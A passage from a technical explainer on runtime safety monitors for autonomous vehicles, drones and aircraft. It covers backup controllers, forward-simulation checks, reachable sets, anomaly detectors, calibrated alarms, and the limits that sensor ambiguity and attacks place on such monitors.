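Many of these sets have no thickness. A stationary car leaves its set at the slightest push, and a spacecraft is never exactly on an ellipse. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that pulls the system back towards the set, or a larger invariant region around it. A larger backup set also allows a shorter simulation, because the escape reaches it sooner, but engineers must do more work in advance to find it.

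If the simulated escape from the next state does not reach the backup set, the monitor rejects the command. This is safe as long as the current state passed the check in the previous cycle, because an escape from it still exists. But if a gust has pushed the aircraft off its predicted path, or a new obstacle has appeared in the last tenth of a second, there may be no working escape from the current state either. The algorithm still applies the backup command, but without any guarantee, and the most it can do may be to limit the damage from a collision.

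### A correct algorithm with a wrong model

The car from the earlier example is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 1.8 metres per second, and its primary controller commands full acceleration. One cycle of 0.1 seconds would bring it to the state $(-1.815, 1.9)$.

The monitor simulates full braking at 1 metre per second squared from there instead of evaluating $h$. The car takes 19 simulated steps to stop and covers $1.9^2/2 = 1.805$ metres. It ends up standing still one centimetre from the wall, which is in the backup set, so the monitor accepts the command, as it did with the precomputed safe set. The backup controller brakes from the next cycle on.

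If the real brakes are 20 per cent weaker than modelled, stopping from 1.9 metres per second takes $1.9^2/(2 \times 0.8) \approx 2.26$ metres, but the car has only 1.815. It hits the wall at 0.84 metres per second, about 1.3 seconds after braking starts. The algorithm contains no mistake, and the monitor carried out every step correctly. The brakes are already fully on by the time measurements show that the car is slowing too little.

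At 1.8 metres per second, the car needs 2.03 metres to stop with the weak brakes, so it was already too late to stop in time when this cycle began. A monitor with the correct braking figure would have had to intervene in an earlier cycle.

Tests on real machines reveal such errors. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a Simplex design kept the system safe in simulation, but the physical machine had dynamics that the model lacked, so the engineers had to adjust the prediction horizon to create safety margins.

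### Other weak points

The monitor checks only a list of points, and the path between two of them may cross a limit. A car at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between points 0.1 seconds apart, so the check could miss a lamp post between them. No part of the car's path is more than 1 metre from a checked point, so requiring a margin of 1 metre at every point prevents such misses. Smaller steps need a smaller margin but more computing. Hobbs and colleagues consider a plain list of points good enough for most practical purposes, though it is not strictly a proof. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has the same limitation. Its theorem requires a condition to hold at every instant of the simulated manoeuvre, but its program enforces the condition only on a grid of instants.

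Errors also grow with the length of the simulation. If the model omits a constant acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, the predicted position is off by 5 centimetres after one second, 20 centimetres after two and 5 metres after ten. An error in the starting state also grows. If the car's speed is really 2.0 metres per second instead of the measured 1.9, its stopping distance is 20 centimetres longer than predicted, twenty times the margin in the example.

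The simulation takes time to compute, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens when the result is late. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says developers must report such a monitor's maximum latency, along with its stopping set, safe set, control authority and the sensors it depends on.

What others will do is often the hardest thing to predict. A car ahead moving at 20 metres per second will travel 40 metres in the next two seconds if it keeps its speed, but only 24 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A monitor designed for the worst case intervenes often. Using the most likely behaviour instead reduces interventions, but the guarantee then holds only if the other driver behaves as the model predicts.

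### One trajectory or all of them

A single simulated trajectory shows what happens if the model, the starting state and the surroundings are exactly as assumed. A stronger check computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at time $t$, given bounds on measurement error and disturbances. The monitor permits the command only if the whole set stays within the safety limits and ends in the backup set, which must itself be invariant under every allowed disturbance. The exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute, so programs compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The monitor may therefore intervene needlessly, but its check covers every case within the assumed bounds.

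If the car's engineers know only that the brakes deliver between 0.8 and 1 metre per second squared, the car could stop anywhere from 1 centimetre before the wall to 44 centimetres beyond it, so the monitor rejects the command. As with a precomputed set, the safety claim covers only the stated range, and measurements can at best support that range with some statistical confidence.

The amount of extra computation varies widely. Hobbs and colleagues explain that for some systems, one simulation with twice as many variables yields a box that contains the reachable set. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) computed reachable sets for seven robots with 28 variables in all. This took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop when the starting positions and speeds were uncertain, and about 2 milliseconds with new disturbances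 at every step. The robots' equations of motion were linear, which makes reachable sets easy to compute. Mehmood and colleagues considered the computation intractable for large nonlinear systems, and they simulated single trajectories in their aircraft study.

### A backup that nobody has verified

The original Simplex design needs a verified backup controller, which is hard to build for a machine with complicated dynamics. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement. Their monitor stores a list of commands that it has already found to be permanently safe, meaning the system can carry out the list and then repeat the last command forever without ever breaking a limit.

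In each cycle, the primary controller proposes one command and the backup controller adds a sequence of commands to follow it. The monitor simulates this new list of commands. If the list is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the old list. The first command on the stored list then goes to the machine.

Their safety theorem states that the system stays safe, whatever the two controllers produce, if it starts with a permanently safe list and the monitor accepts only permanently safe lists. The proof is a short induction. At every step the monitor holds a list that is safe from the current state, and it replaces that list only with another safe one. The system also stays safe if a controller crashes or answers too late, because the machine continues with the old list.

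A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the primary controller always keeps control under three conditions: each of its commands leaves an escape, the backup controller finds an escape whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every valid list. Real controllers will not fully meet these conditions, but this second theorem shows that the architecture itself causes no needless interventions.

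One drawback of a stored list of commands is that it cannot correct for a gust, as a braking controller can, so the reachable set widens with each step.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, and the monitor used the same kind of model as the simulator, so the tests could not expose an error in that model.

In the first case, robots on a circle each tried to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers planned with an optimiser, which the researchers stopped early to make it unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller's plan at the eleventh step would have put two of them on crossing paths. The monitor rejected it, and the stored list brought all seven to safety. With twelve robots, the monitor fell back on the stored list ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of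 1.7.

In the second case, F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second (about 246 metres per second). The backup controller used neural networks that other researchers had developed to issue turn commands to pairs of uncrewed aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the monitor enforcing a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas the monitor allowed them to come as close as 1,600 feet and fly much straighter routes.

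With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Under the monitor the aircraft formed a kind of roundabout that nobody had programmed, and the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. An F-16 at that speed covers the spare half foot in 0.6 milliseconds, so a margin like this is possible only where the monitor predicts the motion perfectly. (The limit does leave another 1,000 feet before a near collision.)

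Computing time was also a constraint. The program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor could simulate fifteen aircraft only about 7 seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The crossing takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or parallel processors would help. Mehmood and colleagues describe the architecture as reducing a safety proof to a problem of making the checks fast enough.

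### Intervening too early

A forward-simulation monitor accepts a command only if the backup would work immediately afterwards, so it sometimes rejects a command even though the primary controller's own plan is safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify this as a structural weakness and compare three ways of handling the switch between the primary controller and the backup.

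The standard monitor, called model predictive shielding, simulates one cycle of the primary controller and then the backup. A second design, gatekeeper, simulates the primary controller for many different lengths of time, up to several seconds, before the backup takes over, and searches for the latest switch at which the escape still succeeds. Since one cycle is among the times it tries, gatekeeper permits the primary controller in every state where the standard monitor does, and in some others. The third design, the backup control barrier function, is a safety filter that imposes a barrier condition along the simulated escape.

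In one simulated test, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket in the side wall. Under the standard monitor and the barrier function, it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once, then left the pocket and reached the goal. The primary controller was in charge 87.5 per cent of the time under gatekeeper, 55.3 per cent under the standard monitor and 28.8 per cent under the barrier function. In a second test, on a simulated motorway with a clear lane ahead, gatekeeper never intervened. The standard monitor left the primary controller in charge only 67.5 per cent of the time because it kept ordering unnecessary lane changes.

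Trying many switching times took gatekeeper 10.9 milliseconds per decision in the corridor, compared with 1.3 for the standard monitor. Running the simulations in parallel reduced gatekeeper's time to 1.3 milliseconds. All these times fit easily within a 100-millisecond cycle, but they are averages over just five runs in each test. The standard monitor needs only the primary controller's current command, whereas gatekeeper must predict what that controller will do over the next several seconds. This is possible for a simple path follower but not for a human pilot, and it is difficult for a network whose next command depends on a camera image that does not exist yet.

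### Simulating the wrong controller

Some monitors simulate only the primary controller and switch to the backup when the simulated path leads to a violation. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) use a three-state example in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* to show that this popular method is unsafe. The monitor lets the primary controller move from the starting state to a second state because that state breaks no limit, but from there both controllers lead to a crash.

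The same can happen with the car. Suppose the monitor simulates half a second of full acceleration from $x_1 = -2$ and a speed of 1.8. The car would end up 0.975 metres from the wall, so the monitor detects no violation and permits the command. But the car would then be moving at 2.3 metres per second and need 2.6 metres to stop. A longer simulation may catch this case, but in another system even more time can pass between a violation becoming unavoidable and occurring.

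Miller and colleagues compared three switching rules in simulations of vehicles following a leader. One rule simulated the primary controller's trajectories, another computed its reachable sets, and the third was a neural network that had learned when to switch. The table shows the time per decision and the share of time the primary controller was in control, for the starting conditions on which the network had trained.

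| Scenario | Simulated trajectories | Reachable sets | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.9 ms, 70% | 4.9 ms, 12% | 3.6 ms, 54% |
| Vehicle in a plane | 6.8 ms, 69% | 39.9 ms, 36% | 3.3 ms, 53% |
| The same with an obstacle | 26.7 ms, 52% | 97.2 ms, 78% | 3.4 ms, 53% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 361 ms, 66% | 193 ms, 65% | 3.8 ms, 89% |
| Four following aircraft | no result | 876 ms, 54% | 6.2 ms, 47% |

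Reachable sets took four to six times as much computing time as trajectories in the simpler scenarios, but less in the scenario with aircraft among obstacles, so computing time depends heavily on the problem and the software. The learned rule was fast in every scenario because it only requires evaluating a network.

With other starting conditions, the trajectory rule violated the safety distance in two cruise-control runs, and the reachable-set rule did so in one. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the flaw in their three-state example. That explanation does not quite fit, because in the cruise-control scenario they checked against states from which the backup controller can recover, which their theorem proves is safe. However, the theorem requires the system to start in such a state, and perhaps it did not.

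### Switching rules learned by trial and error

The learned rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Miller and colleagues gave one point for every step with the primary controller in charge, and they worked out how large the penalty for a violation must be. Each later reward counts slightly less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so even an endless run earns at most $r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The penalty is

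$$p = -\frac{r_{max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)},$$

where $n$ is the number of states, or in practice the number of steps in a run. The factor $\gamma^n$ ensures that a violation outweighs all possible rewards even if it comes late. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points. A switching rule whose true total is not negative must therefore be safe.

But training does not guarantee that the algorithm finds such a rule. Miller and colleagues chose the best-performing network from those that had shown no violations in tests. In 100 randomised runs per scenario, neither this network nor the reachable-set rule caused a violation. The guarantee of the whole architecture depends on the switching rule, which here is an unverified network with at least half a million parameters.

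Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, had avoided neural networks for this reason. Their rule is a weighted sum of nine quantities, such as the aircraft's speed, the wind and the distance to the edge of the permitted airspace, so an engineer can read and check it. The aircraft was a simulated six-rotor drone, and its backup was to switch off the rotors and release a parachute.

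Training was difficult because releasing the parachute is irreversible. The algorithm learns by occasionally trying a random action, and in a flight of hundreds of steps it nearly always released the parachute, so it had no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting training from flights that followed a simple rule, which releases the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

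Without a monitor, the drone left its airspace in about a quarter of flights in random winds. At the same rate of parachute releases, the learned rule kept it inside more often than the fixed-distance rule did. Designers can raise the penalty for a release to get fewer unnecessary releases, but the drone will then leave the airspace more often. The simulated parachute affected only the drone's vertical motion, whereas a drone under a real parachute may drift out of the airspace with the wind.

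### Monitoring the mission as well

A safe command can still make a car skip a required stop or use too much fuel. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the monitor to such failures. Before a high-level command takes effect, their monitor simulates the car under that command for several steps. At each step it checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to collision and the margin to the road's edge. It also checks whether the car can still visit its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its fuel budget. If any check fails, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

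Tsai and Hariri tested this in a simple motorway simulator with deliberately faulty commands, using 108 runs per method. Without a monitor, the car completed its mission in 44 per cent of runs, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did not improve on that. The new monitor raised the figure to 73 per cent, and each decision took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Entries into restricted areas fell from 31 to 15 per cent. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method with a learned driving controller, success rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

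With a single-step simulation, the monitor detected problems too late, triggered the fallback about 17 times per run and achieved 52 per cent. With four steps, it triggered the fallback about 5 times per run and achieved 72 per cent, and longer simulations added almost nothing. On journeys without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8 per cent of good commands.

The monitor still failed in 30 runs. The fallback had taken over in all of them, and 24 involved a breach of driving safety, often in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that detection mostly works and that the fallback is too weak. The design makes such failures likely because the monitor simulates only the proposed command, not the fallback. It can therefore permit a command after which the fallback can no longer keep the vehicle safe.

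## What happens when the monitor cannot see the true state

Every monitor described so far relies on an estimate of where the system is and what surrounds it. Safety margins can compensate for small errors in that estimate, but they do not protect a pedestrian who is missing from it.

In open surroundings such as city streets, the weakest assumption behind the safety proofs is that the monitor knows the true state. An aircraft can measure its own position and speed with conventional instruments. A car's monitor must also know where other people are, which often takes machine learning, so the monitor then depends on the same kind of component it is supposed to supervise.

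### Simple guards or trustworthy networks

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast two responses. In the dependability perspective, engineers put as little trust as possible in learned components and surround them with guards, which are monitors and backups simple enough to understand almost completely. In the trustworthiness perspective, they try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two and work mostly from the dependability end.

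One approach divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of its surroundings (the world model), and action, which uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional software can usually check an action against the world model, but if the model is wrong, passing the check doesn't show that the action is safe.

Some tasks avoid this difficulty. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can supply its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change a task to make this kind of safeguard possible. For example, a shuttle bus with its own track does not need to recognise cyclists.

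For a car in traffic, the nearest equivalent is automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it is enough, because cars have many kinds of accident. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also present the counterargument that in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, however it got into danger, so a few simple guards might be enough if engineers could show that the right one always acts.

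A guard with learned perception could detect danger earlier and respond more gently, but nobody yet knows how to assure it to the level required for a safety-critical guard.

### Whether diverse sensing escapes the circle

One remedy is to give the monitor its own perception system, with different sensors, software or training data. If each system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and the failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters.

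Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. Showing that the failures are independent would take an infeasible amount of testing, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are, since some scenes are hard for any system. They ask whether any training set would have included a scene like the San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a driverless car. If the second system fails in a tenth of the cases where the first one does, both miss the pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times the rate the multiplication gives.

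Diverse sensors can also disagree. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers now have better ways to combine sensor data, but nobody knows how to assure those methods either.

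They compare several ways of arranging guards:

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Backup guard with conventional sensing | Assured, but its interventions may be crude and its coverage incomplete |
| Guard that uses the primary system's world model | Not assurable |
| Guard with its own learned perception and world model | Not assurable |
| Guard that uses one world model built by diverse perception systems | Weakly assured |
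| The same, plus a backup guard with conventional sensing | Assured, with fewer crude interventions |

A separate world model for the guard adds little because either model could be faulty. Comparing them would reveal disagreements, but it might also cause many false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a single model that continually predicts what the sensors should detect next. A large prediction error prompts a slower, more careful analysis. For instance, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the software can check whether another vehicle is hiding it.

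Even this design can miss a hazard. If the perception software cannot detect white trucks against clouds, the world model will neither contain nor predict one. The sensor readings will then appear to confirm the model's prediction until the car collides with a white truck.

The proposal for layered guards is modeled on nuclear power stations, where a limitation system keeps the plant within safe bounds so that the more disruptive emergency shutdown is rarely necessary. In a car, a learned safety system could serve as the limitation system. If the primary system misclassifies an obstacle as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the safety system, which detects the obstacle without identifying it, could change lanes before the conventional backup has to brake hard.

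In this arrangement, diversity supports only the claim that the backup will need to act less often. Safety still depends on the backup, so the design avoids the circularity only where conventional sensing can detect every relevant hazard.

To make that more achievable, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to operate) into much narrower "micro-ODDs", each with its own backup guard. In dense traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and select the guard. They think this may be simple enough to do without machine learning, but the design is an untested proposal, and a wrong selection would leave the car with an unsuitable guard.

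### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another approach is to keep the learned perception and try to detect when it has become unreliable. Networks tend to fail on inputs that differ from their training data, so many monitors check for such inputs.

One common detector is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on the same images as the perception network, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes detectors of this type for airport images, a driving simulator and an underwater vehicle. Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), which includes flight tests, also has a section on the topic.

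The network can read an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar-looking one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes detectors of unfamiliar input as heuristics that correlate with perception errors but guarantee nothing. It cites a proof that in several settings, no algorithm can learn to detect such input with the usual statistical guarantees. Engineers also have to decide how large an error counts as a failure, because no estimate is exact.

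A perception network can also estimate its own uncertainty. These estimates are calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 90 per cent probability happen 90 per cent of the time. But calibration on familiar images does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, where the network may be confident and badly wrong.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check compares measurements with each other and with known facts, so it can catch some errors that a system makes with high confidence. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a check built for aircraft that find the runway by camera. The check adapts a method from satellite navigation, where receivers compare redundant signals to detect a faulty one.

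Their network locates known points, such as the runway's corners, in the camera image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. An optimiser then finds the position and orientation of the aircraft that best explain these points. From this estimate, the monitor calculates where the points should appear in the image and compares the result with the network's output. If $r_i$ is the part of the discrepancy in coordinate $i$ that no small change in position or orientation could explain, and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation, the test statistic is

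$$s = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

A large $s$ means that the points do not fit the known shape of the runway. With $K$ points there are $2K$ image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six of them. If the network's uncertainties are correct, $s$ therefore approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $2K-6$ degrees of freedom. Four corners leave two degrees of freedom, and $s$ would then exceed 9.2 in only 1 per cent of good images. A monitor that rejects images above this value would have a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. (The printed algorithm compares the probability density with the threshold, which would reject good images. The rule works with the cumulative probability instead.)

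Valentin and colleagues tested the system on a dataset of runway images. The network was more accurate than the architectures they compared it with, and its uncertainties were well calibrated.

However, the check misses errors that are consistent with another possible position. If the network shifts all four corners to where they would appear from five metres further left, they fit the runway perfectly and $s$ is zero. The four corners give eight coordinates and there are six unknowns, so the check can detect only two independent kinds of error. Using eight points instead of four would raise that to ten, but the check would still miss errors that match another possible position.

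### Inferring risk from noisy observations

A probabilistic monitor combines a whole series of readings with a model of how the surroundings behave. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's perception software reports the vehicle's position with some error. After a series of observations $\tau$, the estimated risk is

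$$R(\tau) = \sum_s P(s \mid \tau)\, r(s),$$

where $P(s \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the true state is $s$ given the observations, and $r(s)$ is the risk in that state, such as the probability of a crash within a certain number of steps. The monitor raises an alarm if $R(\tau)$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that a stationary vehicle is on the runway, and that the perception software is right 90 per cent of the time. After one report that the runway is clear, the probability that the vehicle is there falls to

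$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 1.2\%.$$

A second report of no vehicle lowers the probability that one is present from 1.2 to 0.14 per cent, but only if the errors in the two reports are independent. If sun glare would cause the same error both times, the second report adds no information and the probability stays at 1.2 per cent. If fog makes the software miss half of all vehicles, the probability after the first report is actually 5.8 per cent. The monitor therefore needs an accurate model of the sensor to estimate the probability correctly.

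It may be impossible to put a probability on what the vehicle's driver will do, so Junges and colleagues calculate the highest risk over all behaviour the model allows. The standard way of tracking the possible states can then need memory that grows exponentially, but they found an alternative whose computing time grows only polynomially.

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* requires the model to be known in advance. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn it from simulation runs. They represent each probability in the model as an interval, which narrows as data accumulate, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor using the true probabilities would. But even an ideal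 monitor can be wrong about a particular situation, because it relies only on observations.

In most tests, the learned monitor was more cautious than the ideal one, so it had fewer missed detections, with only slightly more false alarms. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some relevant variables. Monitors trained directly on the data, without a model of the system, were less accurate. In one test with two robots, a model with single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, though usually not by much.

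The method does not yet scale well. It worked on the airport model with 1,170 states, but with 10,760 states the estimates of every monitor tested were far from ideal, and a run on a model twice that size did not finish in 12 hours. A busy street would need a much larger model. The learned probabilities describe the simulator, which may differ from the real street.

### Calibrated alarms and their bound

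Sinha and colleagues turn an unreliable anomaly score into an alarm with a known limit on missed detections. Their main example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates its heading and its distance from the centreline from camera images, and other sensors measure its speed. The backup manoeuvre is to brake to a stop, which does not require the camera.

The backup must be available whenever the alarm goes off, so in each cycle a planner chooses a command that keeps a backup set within reach using only the measurements that remain reliable. In one simulation, a drone had to fly across a road on which it must not land. The planner kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed the drone, and sent it across once it could reach a landing place on the far side. With a planner that looked for an escape only after the vision failed, the drone came down on the road.

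To calibrate the alarm, Sinha and colleagues first decide how much perception error the planner can tolerate, which in the taxiing example is 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. A larger error counts as a fault. They then do calibration runs in which they know the true state, and record the anomaly score at the first fault in each run.

Suppose that 99 runs contain a fault and the engineers accept missing 5 per cent of faults. They rank the runs by anomaly score and set the alarm to go off at any score above the fifth lowest. If a new fault arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. The alarm misses the fault only if its score takes one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent. This method is called conformal prediction. The miss rate stays at 5 per cent however poorly the anomaly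 score separates faulty runs from normal ones, but a poor score causes more false alarms.

The general bound is

$$\Pr(\text{missed detection} \mid \text{fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is the share of faults that the engineers are prepared to miss, 5 per cent in the example.

$|A|$ is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. The term $1/(|A|+1)$ covers rounding, because a score's rank must be a whole number. It is 1 per cent for 99 such runs and 5 per cent for 19. The bound cannot be smaller than this term, so guaranteeing a missed-detection rate of one in a billion would take about a billion such runs.

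The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P, P')$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. $P$ describes the true state, the estimated state and the anomaly score at the first fault during calibration, and $P'$ describes the same quantities in deployment, for faults that no earlier alarm has pre-empted. With a distance of 0.2, a tolerance of 4 per cent and 99 recorded faults, the bound guarantees only that the alarm misses at most 25 per cent of faults. If deployment brings a kind of fault absent from calibration, the distance can approach 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

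Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can tightly bound this distance without further assumptions. It is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the engineers collect the calibration data with the same planner, using the true state to trigger the backup at the first fault. But the monitor's user cannot tell from the calibration data whether the conditions will stay the same.

They tested the method in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a network trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings. In a demonstration without the alarm, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. The researchers then calibrated the alarm on 100 runs in varying weather and tested it on 900 more. The missed-detection rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and even a bound of 5 per cent produced almost no false alarms. With a bound of 10 per cent, the aircraft never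 went more than the permitted 6 metres from the centreline, and more than 80 per cent of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have failed.

The calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather, so the total variation distance was zero by design. The results therefore support the calibration method but do not show how the alarm would perform in new conditions. The design also has no way to return control to the primary controller after an alarm.

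### Taxiing demonstrations and what followed

The Collins Aerospace demonstration that Cofer presented in 2020 used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the project page of Assured Autonomy, the research programme that supported it. Of its three position monitors, the preferred one used GPS velocity to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, a second monitor took over, using conventional image processing. Its estimates also corrected the GPS monitor's position. If neither worked, a third monitor continued from the last good estimate with inertial sensors. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and its result helped the system recover after it had slowed or stopped.

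The engineers tested a network trained on morning images in the afternoon and one trained only on afternoon images at noon, and the monitors intervened both times. Cofer presents these tests as examples and gives no rates of missed detections or false alarms. The task also suited conventional monitors, because they can measure an aircraft's distance from a painted line on a known runway without machine learning, and they did not have to detect people or vehicles.

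A related system at NASA's Ames Research Center depended more heavily on its networks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, uses the X-Plane flight simulator to study an aircraft with a camera on its wing and two interchangeable networks. Once a second, a monitor called R2U2 checks rules about the order and duration of events. Under one rule, an aircraft already on the right side of the runway must not point further right for more than 10 seconds. The position and heading in this rule both come from the network that the monitor supervises, so the rule cannot detect the danger if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline. He and Schumann added navigation signals such as GPS to improve the monitor, but they do not treat these signals as verified.

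The measurements mainly served to set the rules. A run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the centreline. A network trained on images from 9 a.m. performed satisfactorily in the morning and best around noon. After 2 p.m. its success rate fell sharply because the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera. The resulting rule allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which still includes half an hour of the weaker period.

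They also simulated dirt on the lens. The first network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the second was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when dirt appears in those places. These results show when each network works, but not how often the monitor would catch a failure.

Collins later moved from taxiing to avoiding other aircraft in flight. Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a system on a test aircraft in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose an avoidance path. The monitor predicts where both paths would lead and selects one. The engineers again included a deliberately defective network. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* calls the work a flight demonstration. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, so no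 network had to find it in an image. The demonstration therefore avoided the problem of perception, which Cofer's 2023 presentation names as the hardest use of neural networks to verify.

Learned taxiing has since moved to a real aircraft. Boeing partnered with EASA, the European aviation regulator, to study a taxi system that uses machine learning. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing demonstrated automated taxiing in a Cessna Caravan at NASA Ames to help establish what regulators should require. The project was on the programme of EASA's August 2025 conference in Cologne (EASA, 2025).

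### When two situations produce the same readings

All these methods need some difference in the data between safe and dangerous situations. Without one, no monitor can tell them apart.

Suppose the car from the earlier examples, moving at 1.8 metres per second, has only one distance sensor, which reads 2 metres. If the reading is correct, the car can accelerate for one more cycle and still stop in time. If the reading is 30 centimetres too high, the wall is 1.7 metres away and the car must brake now. The monitor receives the same data in both cases, so it must make the same decision. It either brakes unnecessarily when the reading is correct or lets the car hit the wall when the reading is too high.

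*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for a linear model of a mobile phone network with a learned controller. Some measurements come from devices the operator does not control, so other people may be able to corrupt them. If corrupted measurements can make a safe and an unsafe course of events look identical, any monitor that uses only those measurements must give up either safety or availability. More computing power, more training data or a better model would not help, because the monitor's input is the same in both cases.

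Engineers can calculate the risk from random sensor errors using how often they occur. But when an error is deliberate, "no rate characterises it", as Al-Eryani puts it. A low missed-detection rate from calibration runs therefore does not support any claim about deliberately corrupted measurements.

A monitor can still preserve safety if it acts on the worst state compatible with the readings. The car's monitor would brake as if the wall were 30 centimetres closer than measured. This reduces availability, since anyone who can influence the readings may be able to force the backup to take over. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that considered all compatible states kept the network within its safety limit, while one that relied on a single compatible state never switched to the backup and let the network go far beyond the limit.

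Extra sensors can remove the ambiguity. If one of two distance sensors may be corrupt and they disagree, the monitor cannot tell which is right, but with three sensors the two correct ones agree. In general, if up to $q$ measurements may be corrupt, those left after removing any $2q$ must still determine the relevant quantity. Al-Eryani proves that, for noiseless measurements, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to guarantee safety without intervening too early.

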